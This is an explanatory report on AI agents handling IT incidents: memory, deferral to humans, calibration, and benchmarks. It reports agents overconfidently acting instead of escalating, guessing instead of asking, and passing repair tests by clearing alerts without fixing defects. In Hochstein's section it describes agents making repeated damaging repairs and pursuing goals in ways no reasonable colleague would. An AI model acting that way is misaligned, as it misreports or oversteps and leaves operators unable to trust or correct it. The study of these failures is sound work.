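A vector lookup always returns something, because some past incident is always the nearest. Li and colleagues measured how often different kinds of lookup returned a playbook for the 30 new faults, where no playbook was relevant. The vector lookup returned one for all 30, the detectors for 9, and a language model that read the playbooks and chose among them for about 5.

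SDO's agent checked the irrelevant playbooks against the live system and discarded them, but it processed about 18 percent more text in the median incident. The agent had more trouble discarding the full record of an earlier investigation. In a separate run of 200 incidents, it solved 62.7 percent without memory and 59.4 percent when given the five most similar past investigations to read. When it searched through all past investigations itself, it solved only 31.8 percent and took longer. Li and colleagues found that once an early result looked relevant, the agent kept pursuing that explanation even when later evidence supported a different one.

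When Huang and colleagues gave agents three successful investigations of similar past incidents, the two stronger models got worse and the two weaker ones got better. The examples may help weaker models by showing them how to investigate, while stronger models can already do that and may only be misled towards the wrong cause. If so, raw histories will help less as models improve. But the tests are small, and GPT-5.5's largest fall, from 54.5 to 27.3 percent on the telecoms system, seems to amount to 3 incidents out of 11.

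Similar past incidents can fail to help even when the archive contains the right cause. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) divided the incidents for each root cause about equally between the archive and the test, so every cause in the test had precedents. Past investigations clearly improved results on an online-shop application but slightly worsened them on a larger train-ticket application. They suggest that similar symptoms led to records of incidents with a different cause, and that those records left out the checks the new incident needed.

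The table shows the percentage of incidents the agents got right in these three experiments. Scoring differs between experiments, so only comparisons within a row mean much.

| Experiment | No past incidents | Similar incidents | Lessons or playbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.7 | 59.4 | 65.4 |
| Huang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 51.2 | 45.3 | 66.0 |
| Huang and colleagues, GLM-5.2 | 46.2 | 43.4 | 65.8 |
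| Huang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.8 | 34.1 | 55.7 |
| Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 | 20.3 | 30.8 | 48.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, online shop, three models | 70 | 79 | 71 |
| Wang and colleagues, train tickets, three models | 58 | 56 | 60 |

*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) examines programming tasks that agents solved without memory but failed with it. Some memories were similar to the task only on the surface and led the agents to make wrong assumptions, as happened to the shop's agent on Friday. Other memories described how to check a solution, and the agents ran that check, passed it and stopped too early.

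### Lessons instead of histories

In every row of the table, lessons and playbooks beat having no past incidents, though sometimes only slightly. A lesson leaves out most of the details that make an old incident look like a new one. Huang and colleagues describe an engineer at a large cloud company who blamed an outage on a database because its active sessions had dropped from 391 to 52. Repairing the database did not help because the cause was an overloaded container. The engineer noted that session counts fluctuate under load and are not proof by themselves. When another service failed six days later, the same engineer checked the containers first and quickly found the fault.

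In Huang and colleagues' system, OpsHarness, the agent writes such rules itself. Part of the system's advantage comes from general instructions and tools, but for GPT-5.5 the lessons account for about 13 points of the 15-point advantage.

A lesson from one incident can easily be wrong, so OpsHarness tests each proposed change before adopting it. With the change, the agent must be more accurate or cost less on the incidents that suggested it, and do no worse on a separate set of past incidents. About 37 percent of proposals failed this test. Huang and colleagues also compared versions of the system over a sequence of incidents. By the end, accuracy was 83 percent with tested lessons, 43 percent with no lessons and 33 percent with lessons adopted without the full test. In one case, the agent had missed several network faults and decided to give network anomalies more weight. That helped with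 those incidents, but the agent then blamed the network for processor and memory faults that it had previously diagnosed correctly.

Deleting a wrong entry from an agent's memory does not undo all the harm, because the agent still lacks the correct information. *StateWise* (2026) tested an operations agent on 150 cases in which one memory record mattered. The agent scored 80.7 percent on task outcomes with the correct record and 45.3 percent with the record removed. With an error in the record, it did much worse than with the correct one and sometimes took unsafe actions. Many organisations would build such a memory from their own incident reports, whose root-cause labels can be as unreliable as Microsoft's.

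Designers also have to decide how long a memory should last. With RCACopilot's setting, an incident loses half its weight in about 2.3 days. *Incident Memory* (Agrawal and Suresh Babu, 2026) uses different half-lives for different facts, from seven days for notes on a single incident to five years for the structure of a database. Li and colleagues never delete a playbook for lack of use, because they argue that a playbook needed once a year is the hardest for a responder to work out again. This policy seems right for rare incidents, although an old playbook may describe software that has since changed.

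In principle, a playbook system can withhold guidance when it has nothing relevant. Agrawal and Suresh Babu extracted 39 playbooks from a public log of IT support incidents and compared them with what people had done in 6,934 other incidents. The playbooks covered 84.3 percent of these. The rest were either rare types, with fewer than three examples to learn from, or combinations of several causes, and they write that their system withholds guidance in both cases. But by their count, only 0.3 percent of the incidents had no playbook, so for most of the uncovered incidents the system must have had a playbook that did not fit. The 84.3 percent figure is also generous, because the log records only nine kinds of action, such as reassigning a ticket.

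An agent can use memory more safely as a list of things to check. *OpsMem* (2026) describes an incident at Huawei in which the agent recalled two patterns, an overload and idle connections taking up all the available places. It checked both and found evidence against the overload and for the idle connections. With a list like this, the shop's agent would have looked for a faulty release before proposing the restart, and would have found none.

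### After the first encounter

Huang and colleagues report that most of the incidents OpsHarness still gets wrong involve a kind of fault it has not seen before. The others have very tangled telemetry, and in a sample of those, over three quarters could not be diagnosed by people either.

An agent sometimes lists the correct cause of a new fault without ranking it first. At the cloud company, record lookups kept failing because a database had not synchronised. OpsHarness ranked this cause third, so an engineer tried two others before confirming it. The agent wrote a lesson within the hour, and when the fault came back the next day, the agent ranked the correct cause first and finished in under two minutes.

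Luo and colleagues saw something similar when Lenovo used OpsAgent for 53 days. The agent could not diagnose some failures at first but could when they recurred. It was right in 97 percent of routine incidents, about 70 percent of the total, and in 54 percent of the rest. The rest included every incident with ambiguous symptoms, incomplete evidence or several components involved, so the 54 percent does not measure how well the agent handles new causes.

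Both systems handle a repeat incident well only if somebody correctly resolved the first one. Huang and colleagues ask users for the actual root cause after each diagnosis. Luo and colleagues treat a successful mitigation as confirmation that the diagnosis was right, which is riskier because a mitigation can work for the wrong reason or only for a while. For example, the restart at the shop worked for nine minutes, and an agent that wrote its lesson in that time would have recorded a fifth success for the restart.

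## The theory of when an agent should hand an incident to a person

Chen and colleagues used an old idea from pattern recognition, the reject option, when they let GPT-4 answer "Unseen incident". A machine that reads handwritten postcodes, for example, can reject a smudged one and leave it to a clerk. Chow worked out the best rule for when to reject in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If the penalty is 1 for an error and a fixed amount c for a rejection, the machine should answer only when its probability of being right is at least 1 − c. If the penalty for a rejection is a tenth of that for an error, the machine should reject any postcode it has less than a 90 percent chance of reading correctly.

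Chow's rule takes no account of how well the person receiving the rejected cases will handle them. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed learning to defer, which trains a model to get the best combined results from itself and the person. Their example is a model that often misses melanomas without pigment and therefore passes possible cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, patients are better off with the model's uncertain answer. Madras and colleagues prove that learning to defer reduces to the reject option if the person does equally well on every case. Engineers are unlikely to do equally well on every incident, because they will be better at fixing a fault they have fixed several times than one nobody has seen before.

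Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that when only errors matter, the ideal rule is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. They also allow for a penalty for asking, which matters a good deal when asking means waking someone at night.

### A cost rule for incidents

Let p be the probability that the agent's action is right and q the probability that the person's is. H is the cost of a handover, including the engineer's time and the extra minutes of outage, and W is the cost of a wrong action. A right action costs nothing. The expected cost is (1 − p)W if the agent acts and H + (1 − q)W if it hands over, so handing over is cheaper when

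H + (1 − q)W < (1 − p)W, which simplifies to q − p > H/W.

The person has to be better than the agent by more than H/W to be worth calling. Here are three incidents with H = 20:

| Incident | p | q | W | Cost if the agent acts | Cost of handing over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fault | 0.98 | 0.99 | 500 | 10 | 25 |
| New fault | 0.5 | 0.8 | 500 | 250 | 120 |
| New fault, easily reversed action | 0.5 | 0.8 | 30 | 15 | 26 |

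Knowing that an incident is new is not enough to decide who should handle it. The agent should handle the known fault itself and hand over the new one, unless its action on the new fault is easy to reverse, such as sending a little traffic to a spare server. The agent's chance of being right about the new fault is still only one in two, but a mistake it can easily reverse does little more harm than waking somebody.

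Novelty usually lowers q as well as p. If the engineer also had only an even chance with the new fault, handing it over would cost 270, and the agent should keep it even at W = 500. Flight crews did badly in emergencies without a checklist, so the engineer's chance could easily be that low.

W can also be hard to judge. Restarting the shop's payment service seemed likely to do little harm even if it was the wrong action, but forty customers paid twice.

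### When the agent's estimate is wrong

The agent can only estimate p. Suppose that for the new fault, with W = 500, it estimates 0.95 when the true value is 0.5. Since 0.8 − 0.95 is negative, the agent keeps the case, and the expected cost is 250 instead of 120. Any estimate above 0.76 leads to the same mistake.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove a related result for agents that hand over to a person who is always right. The expected cost rises the more an agent systematically over- or underestimates its accuracy, because an overconfident agent acts when it should hand over and an underconfident one calls people unnecessarily.

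Confidence is least reliable on unfamiliar cases because it depends on a track record. An agent is well calibrated if it is right about 95 percent of the time when it reports 95 percent confidence. Engineers can check this against past incidents and correct the figures, but the correction holds only for similar incidents. For a new incident, the agent bases its confidence on familiar cases that resemble it. At the online shop, the restart had worked all four times. None of those outages involved a slow payment provider, so they gave no reason to doubt the restart on Friday.

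Checking the agent's average confidence could easily miss the problem, because a few new incidents barely change that average, just as they barely change the average error.

Some deferral rules nevertheless depend on the agent's own rating of its confidence. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) includes instructions for a support agent that rates its confidence as high, medium or low and leaves customer inquiries to on-call engineers when the rating is low. This rule protects customers only if the agent gives low ratings to the answers it gets wrong.

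### Whether a detector can learn to spot unfamiliar cases

An organisation could instead use a separate detector for unfamiliar cases and hand over whatever it flags. Computer scientists call this out-of-distribution detection. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) investigates when it is possible in principle. The detector learns only from known cases and must then sort a mixture of known and new ones. Fang and colleagues call the problem learnable if a single algorithm, given enough known cases, gets as close as we like to the lowest achievable error for every combination of known and new cases under consideration.

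Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible if those combinations are unrestricted. Known and new cases can then overlap, as when a new fault produces exactly the same telemetry as an old one, and more examples of the old fault don't help. Several impossibility results hold even when known and new cases never overlap. For example, if the detectors are fully connected neural networks, the problem is then learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

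Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that even when known and new cases don't overlap, a detector may be unable to learn to tell them apart. This holds even if the detector can take any form and there is no fixed limit on how many examples it needs. However many known cases it has seen, the boundary between known and new could still lie in infinitely many places.

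They also prove that detection can work when every new case is more than some distance τ from every case that could count as known. The detector can then accept anything within τ of a recorded case and flag the rest, which is the formula from Boult and colleagues with τ as the threshold. It never misses a new case, and its false alarms become rarer as the archive grows. Fang and colleagues similarly find that detection is learnable for images when the new ones clearly differ from the known ones in content and style.

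A failure that fills the logs with error messages nobody has seen is probably very different from every incident in the archive, so even a simple detector should catch it. The shop's Friday incident was much more similar to the earlier ones, with the same alert and the same exhausted database connections. The theorems give little assurance that a detector will catch incidents like that, and those are also the incidents where an agent is most likely to apply the wrong fix.

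These are worst-case results, though. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do reasonably well in practice because real data are easier to handle than the worst case. An agent can also gather more evidence, such as the payment provider's response times on Friday.

### Whether agents know when to ask

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight language models decide between acting and escalating. The language models used real data to predict outcomes such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. They were told how accurate a simple statistical model was in cases of that kind, then chose whether to act on their prediction or escalate.

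DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half of its cases, which varied widely. It was 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and 91 percent for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Two other models were so cautious that their estimates were above 100 percent. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. An organisation that replaces the model inside its agent may therefore change the agent's deferral rule without noticing.

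When the models got no accuracy figure, they overestimated their accuracy in 66 percent of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, estimating its accuracy at 80 percent when it was actually 78 percent. But its estimates varied by type of case, from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

Models can learn the arithmetic of escalation easily enough. If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, an agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75 percent. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 64.7 percent of the time at first, and 87.1 percent when it was told the costs and had more time to reason. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on worked examples of the calculation. It then chose correctly practically every time, even on film recommendations, which were not in its training, but the prompt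 still gave it the accuracy figure that the calculation needs. Without that figure, the model made figures up and its score fell to about 84 percent, and nobody can supply an accuracy figure for a fault that has never happened before.

Longer tasks are closer to incident work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct:

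| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may judge themselves better. Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates during the work. Confidence usually fell as the task went on, but by about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones, so it would have been a poor signal for calling a person. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs helped. The share of failed solutions that it rated at least 70 percent likely to be correct fell from 72 percent with the standard instructions to 45 percent.

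*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' stated confidence exceeded their success rate, and suggests that agents tend to justify an action once they have committed to it. According to the paper, the scores are still useful for ranking cases. An organisation could, for example, have people review the least confident tenth of cases without treating the scores as probabilities.

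Knowing when to ask for help is a separate skill from solving the task. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential pieces of information from each of 300 programming and database tasks. Agents could ask a simulated person for them. Four leading models solved 75 to 89 percent of the tasks when they had all the information, but only 4 to 24 percent when they had to work out what to ask. Some models rarely asked and filled the gaps with guesses, while others asked vague questions.

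The gaps were also hard to notice before starting work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of them when it could explore the database, and 11 percent when it had only the task description. If incidents are similar, a deferral rule that runs only when the alert fires will miss much of what an agent could discover a few minutes later. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats escalation as a decision that the agent keeps revisiting. The agent updates its estimated chance of success as it works and hands over when the estimate falls below a threshold that changes over time. It hands over to a stronger model, but the same reasoning applies to handing over to a person.

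According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that on complex tasks the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. Agents can therefore be quite willing to ask, but the finding doesn't show whether they ask about the right things.

Training helps agents ask better questions and predict their own failures. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking precise questions about real gaps. Its questions improved, it solved more tasks, and the gains carried over between programming and database work. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent in a simulated household to match its confidence to the task's outcome. The average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to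 below 0.12. The agent learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such an agent could hand over a type of incident it always gets wrong, but it would be less able to notice when it is going wrong on a type it usually handles well, as at the shop.

### Deferring when the evidence is poor

A deferral rule can also depend on the state of the evidence. *The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) describes CoreSec, which uses fixed rules instead of a language model to find the faulty cable or switch behind an incident in Microsoft Azure's data-centre networks. Its predecessor added up weighted evidence and always identified the device with the highest score as the cause, and 18 to 22 percent of its results were false positives.

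With CoreSec, engineers give each source of telemetry a role. Some sources are enough for a diagnosis on their own, while others are so important that CoreSec makes no diagnosis if their data are out of date. If there is no clear result after 16 minutes, CoreSec does not identify a cause. Automatic repairs stay off, and the on-call engineer gets a list of the missing and conflicting evidence.

In three years CoreSec processed more than 700,000 incidents. False positives fell below 1 percent, and the share of incidents where it abstained fell from 10 to 1.5 percent as engineers added telemetry. The engineers who judged its diagnoses could see its answers, which may have influenced their judgments. But mistakenly triggered repairs fell by about 80 percent, and Gaikwad and Pandey argue that this figure does not depend on those judgments.

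Missing telemetry caused about 60 percent of the abstentions and conflicting telemetry about 39 percent. Events affecting several clusters or a whole data centre caused the rest. Gaikwad and Pandey describe CoreSec as leaving "rare or ambiguous" incidents to people, but its rules don't check whether an incident is rare. If a new fault produced fresh and consistent telemetry that resembled a broken cable, CoreSec would presumably identify a broken cable as the cause. This may matter little in a network where cables and top-of-rack switches account for 98 percent of the causes CoreSec identifies, but most software systems can fail in many more ways.

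CoreSec's developers also found that an automated system can become more certain of a diagnosis by treating its own earlier conclusions as evidence. Early versions used health summaries from neighbouring services, some of which were indirectly based on CoreSec's previous diagnoses. After CoreSec attributed a fault to a switch, the next summary would count as further evidence against that switch. This sometimes hid unrelated failures for hours. An agent that stores its diagnoses and later retrieves them as precedents could have the same problem.

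When an agent hands over an incident, it also has to decide whether to pass on its own diagnosis. Operators told Gaikwad and Pandey that they lose 20 minutes to a confident but wrong diagnosis, because they have to disprove it before they can start the real work. In medicine, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) tested an auditing step that withheld predictions likely to be unreliable, so that the clinician decided without them. The study simulated clinicians and a model predicting deaths, intensive-care admissions and readmissions from hospital data. Withholding the model's weak predictions improved the combined result when the model was better than the clinicians. When the clinicians were better, their judgment alone was often at least as fair to different groups of patients as the filtered advice. Taking the model's uncertainty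 into account improved the filtering further.

When an auditor flags an incident agent's conclusion as unreliable, the agent could hand its evidence to a person without the conclusion. But an auditor that has learned from past cases may miss a bad diagnosis of a new fault.

### Many handovers at once

The cost rule treats every incident separately and assumes that H stays the same. That fails when one event triggers many handovers. Suppose a cloud provider has a new kind of failure, and the agents for 30 services page the same engineer within minutes. (A power cut could do something similar to a city's driverless cars and their remote helpers.)

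For the new fault in the table, handing over is worthwhile as long as it costs less than (q − p)W, which is 150. Suppose the first handover costs 20 and each incident ahead in the queue adds another 20. The seventh handover then costs 140 and the eighth 160, so the agents should act for themselves from the eighth on, even though they have only an even chance of being right. But an agent that has information only about its own incident will estimate the cost of its handover at 20.

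Recognising that the 30 incidents have one cause and handing them over together would be much better. This matters even more if the agents are overconfident, because their mistakes won't be independent. If all 30 agents estimate p at 0.95 and try the same repair, there is a 50% chance that it is wrong in every incident, which would cost 15,000.

Research on learning to defer typically involves one model and one person, with a rule learned from a fixed set of past decisions, as *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes, so most of it does not cover this situation. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves et al., 2024) limits how many cases each person can take in each period, because a workload that balances over a month may still be impossible on a particular day. For incidents, the relevant period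 may be ten minutes.

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the penalty for deferring depends on how busy the experts are, and the system learns when to defer while it operates. It gets human feedback on only some cases, and which ones depends on its own decisions to defer. An agent that learned this way might never find out that it should have handed a new fault to a person.

### The dispute between Tane and Hochstein

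In August 2026 two software engineers disagreed publicly about how far to trust agents with this decision. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that alert thresholds, runbooks and on-call rotations exist because human attention is scarce. Agents can investigate at almost no cost, so he would run thousands of checks where teams now run fifty, and have an agent respond to every alert. The agent would close false alarms and investigate the rest. It would fix what it could through automation or a pull request, which is a proposed software change that an engineer accepts or rejects. Otherwise it would page an engineer with the evidence. He wants agents to call people only for something "genuinely novel". Tane is building a company, Polylane, on this idea.

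He suggests that teams start with their noisiest alert. For two weeks, an agent with read-only access posts its assessment before any engineer looks, and the team counts how often an engineer concludes something the agent did not. The test is safe and easy to run, but the noisiest alert is likely to be about a recurring problem. A good result would show that p is high for known faults but provide very little evidence about new ones.

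In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) accepts that agents will resolve many incidents but worries about the complex one that they can't. Tane expects the agent to page somebody at that point, but Hochstein expects that it may try a repair, make things worse and try again, and that people will come in only after several failures. They would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done to the system, possibly while the agents were still changing it. He points to recent security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, where agents pursued their goals in ways that no reasonable colleague would. He thinks more capable agents may be even harder to predict.

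Tane and Hochstein differ on whether an agent will recognise that an incident is beyond it before doing any damage. Tane's process requires the agent itself to answer the question "Can it fix it?", so in the terms of the cost rule, he relies on the agent's estimate of p. The evidence on overconfidence supports Hochstein, although most of it comes from programming and prediction tasks rather than live incidents.

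But an agent doesn't need to know its limits if its failures do no harm. Suppose the agent always tries first and calls a person if it fails. Let F be the cost of the failed attempt, including the delay, and q′ the person's chance of success afterwards. The expected cost is

(1 − p)(F + H + (1 − q′)W).

Suppose the new fault again has p = 0.5, H = 20 and W = 500, where W is now the cost if the person fails too. In Tane's case, a failed attempt does no damage and the person's chance of success stays at 0.8, so trying first has an expected cost of 60, compared with 120 for calling someone immediately. In Hochstein's case, a failed attempt does 100 worth of damage and lowers the person's chance to 0.6, which raises the expected cost of trying first to 160 and makes calling immediately the better choice.

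The useful safeguards are therefore those that keep F low and q′ high. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with actions that are frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. Each action should have preconditions, a check afterwards and a way to undo it. The paper also recommends keeping a kill switch and sending new cases to people. The kill switch would help if engineers were fighting the agents, and a record of every change would help them work out what had happened. Limiting the agent to one or two attempts, and paging the engineer when the first one fails, would stop it from failing repeatedly before anyone knows.

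An agent also needs options for when it is unsure. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) lets the agent carry out a repair, escalate, gather more evidence or deliberately do nothing. The agent chooses among these under a limit on risk.

Tane's pull requests would address much of Hochstein's objection, because the agent could not change anything until a person approved it. But then somebody has to be awake to approve an urgent repair at night, and Tane wants to end on-call duty. If the agent uses automation instead, it has permission to act, which worries Hochstein.

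There is little direct evidence on this question. Zhao and colleagues examined 22 systems that use language models for operations and found only two that could change a running system, both within narrow limits. Neither had been tested in a controlled comparison in production that measured recovery and harmful side effects, so nobody has good figures for F or q′.

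## Benchmark tests of AI agents on staged and recorded failures

Benchmarks, however, provide many figures for p, the agent's chance of being right. They give agents failures with known causes and measure how many they diagnose or repair. The best scores published in 2026 range from 10 to 100 percent. Models improved quickly during the year, but much of the range comes from differences between the tests.

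### How the tests are built

Someone could test an agent on the shop's Friday incident by building a copy of the shop, sending it artificial customers, slowing down a stand-in for the payment provider and giving the agent access to the running system. Engineers call this fault injection. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses it for 90 problems on Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run the small programs behind an online service. The benchmark can introduce a wrong setting, a bug, an overload or a failing disk, and can add noise, meaning short disturbances unrelated to the failure. A language model grades the agent's diagnosis against a checklist of nine questions (it agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 diagnoses). A program then checks whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy again.

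Testers can also save the telemetry from a failure and give the agent the files. This snapshot takes few resources to use and is identical for every agent. But the agent can't restart a program and watch what happens, so the test can only cover diagnosis and perhaps a written repair plan.

Staged failures can have flaws that real ones don't. Some testers inject a symptom instead of a defect. For example, they may run a tool that keeps killing a program, and then the only fix is to stop the tool. According to Clark and colleagues, 6 of the 36 operations scenarios in ITBench, an older IBM benchmark, work like this. They add that a loop that only restarts programs can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, because it clears the alert without fixing the defect. The shop's agent would have passed such a test on Friday if the test had ended within nine minutes of the restart.

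Recorded failures avoid some of these problems. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the collection on which Luo and colleagues tested OpsAgent, contains 335 failures selected from 1,753 records. The agent gets the telemetry and a question about a half-hour period, such as which component failed and why. It also gets the number of failures and a list of all the possible components and reasons. Even with this help, the best model at launch solved only 11.34 percent.

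Other benchmarks use the reports that engineers write after an incident. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed any sentences that gave away the cause or the remedy, then asked language models to work these out from each report's title and a short summary.

### Results from 2026

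Clark and colleagues tested two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and Stratus, an agent built for operations work. The models were from early 2026. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best. It both diagnosed the failure correctly and repaired it in 60.7 percent of runs without noise and 53.7 percent of runs with noise.

By October, newer models had solved every problem in SREGym-Lite, a smaller version with 17 faults. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cognition's on-call agent scored 100 percent with either GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Cognition ran this evaluation itself, but the public leaderboard also had a competitor, CloudThinker, at 100 percent with GPT-6 Astra. Cognition's chart of each model's best score from July to October starts at 45.1 percent, for Claude Sonnet 5.

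A perfect score on only 17 faults does not rule out a failure rate of 16 percent on such faults, because an agent that fails that often still has about a 5 percent chance of solving all 17 (0.84¹⁷ ≈ 0.05).

Scores were much lower in May on Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), which uses snapshots of 59 Kubernetes incidents. The agent has to name the parts of the system that caused each incident. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 47 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46 and Qwen3.7 Max with 42. The comparable figure in 2025 for the original benchmark, Jha et al.'s *ITBench*, was 11.4 percent of operations scenarios resolved.

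For *ORCA-Bench*, Gong, Choi and colleagues ran an online shop made of 19 small programs for six days and built 1,079 tasks from it. Some tasks have several overlapping faults, and some have no fault at all, to check whether agents invent one. The best of five leading models found every root cause in 25.3 percent of the medium-difficulty incidents. When the agents began with only a vague report, such as "users are reporting site issues", the best score was 10 percent. The tasks are probably less varied than their number makes them look. Fitting 1,079 separate faults into six days would mean a new one about every eight minutes, so many tasks are presumably the same faults with a different report or a longer delay.

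*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on security incidents. The agents investigated copies of the disks of ten computers that the testers had broken into, and wrote reports and a repair plan. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of 23 models, averaging 72.4 percent across detection and planning, but no model found and planned for everything on even one computer. All the models scored higher on detection than on planning, by 34.7 percentage points in the case of GPT-5.5. They usually proposed the obvious first fix and left out much of the rest. That could be dangerous, because attackers who install cryptocurrency-mining software often add a scheduled job that reinstalls it.

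The table shows the best results. CloudIR-Bench is included with the result of a check by hand, described below.

| Test | What the agent gets | What counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym, 90 problems | Running system | Diagnosis and repair | 60.7% |
| SREGym-Lite, 17 faults | Running system | Diagnosis and repair | 100% |
| ITBench-AA, 59 tasks | Snapshot | Diagnosis, with a penalty for extra causes | 47% |
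| ORCA-Bench, 1,079 tasks | Telemetry and source code | Every root cause | 25.3% (medium), 10% (vaguest) |
| CloudIR-Bench, 950 reports | Title and summary | Cause, checked by hand on a sample | 27% |
| SecRespond, 10 computers | Disk copy and security alerts | Detection and repair plan | 72.4% |

The leading models on ITBench-AA and SecRespond are older than the ones that solved SREGym-Lite, so current models would probably do better on both.

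### Why the scores differ so much

An agent has far more to search through when the report is vague. On Friday the shop's alert at least identified checkouts as the problem. An agent told only that something is wrong with the site first has to find out which service to investigate. In ORCA-Bench, that extra step cut the best score by more than half.

When an incident has several overlapping faults, agents score much lower on tests that require them to find every fault than on tests that give credit for each one, even if each fault is fairly easy to find. If an agent has a 60 percent chance of finding each of three faults, and these chances are independent, it will find all three only about 22 percent of the time (0.6³).

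ITBench-AA's scoring is stricter still. An agent that misses any cause scores zero. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its answers that are correct, so an agent that names the only true cause and one wrong one scores 0.5. A score of 47 percent could mean that the agent was exactly right in 47 percent of incidents, or that it found the cause in 94 percent and added one wrong answer each time. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fairly small Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.5 percent on ITBench when agents were graded by the share of true causes they found. The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash scored about 40 percent on ITBench-AA. The tasks and agents differed, but the scoring probably explains a good part of the gap.

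Some answers that lose points on ITBench-AA are partly correct. Agents that investigated for a long time sometimes named the tool that had injected the fault. That tool is the origin of the failure in a staged incident, but the scoring counts it as a false positive.

Access to source code also helps. Without it, every model in ORCA-Bench scored 9 to 16 percentage points lower. This matters for companies that run software they bought, because their agents may never see the code.

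The software around the model also affects the result. Using the same model, Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code solved 60.7 percent of SREGym's problems from start to finish and Stratus solved 54.8 percent. Stratus was slightly better at repairs alone, which Clark and colleagues attribute to its ability to undo a failed attempt and try again. Artificial Analysis and IBM run every model in the same software, so their scores compare models rather than the products companies buy.

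A model can also do well on tests of operations knowledge and still investigate poorly. Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.4 percent on SRE-skills-bench, a benchmark from Rootly, which sells incident-management software, but it failed on about four in ten SREGym problems. Clark and colleagues describe SRE-skills-bench as a set of fixed questions that test domain knowledge.

A result on part of a test may not hold for the whole. Agents found 13 of SREGym's 90 problems especially hard, so a perfect score on 17 problems is stronger evidence that an agent would do well on the rest if those 17 include several of the hard ones.

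Many of these tests come from companies with products to sell, though their interests differ. Cognition benefits if its agent does well. Traversal, which developed ORCA-Bench with researchers at Columbia University and Cornell Tech, sells an operations agent built on its own data infrastructure. ORCA-Bench concludes in its summary that better models will not be enough and that agents need "purpose-built data infrastructure", so low scores for general models support Traversal's case. IBM sells software for IT operations, and Alibaba, whose researchers led SecRespond, sells cloud services and develops the Qwen models. These interests do not make the results wrong. ORCA-Bench and SecRespond are public, so others can repeat them, and a competitor's model came first in Alibaba's test. SREGym is a university project that received support from programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic.

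### How agents go wrong

A score doesn't show why an agent failed, so several groups have read the records of agents' investigations. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, ran five models on all 335 OpenRCA failures, which gave 1,675 runs. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 12.5 percent fully right. They used another AI agent to sort the mistakes into 12 types and checked its classifications by hand. These were the most common:

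| Mistake | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Reading a meaning into the data that isn't there | 71.2% |
| Skipping relevant components or measurements | 63.9% |
| Taking a symptom for the cause | 39.9% |
| Writing analysis code that doesn't work | 27.2% |
| Relying on only one kind of telemetry | 26.9% |

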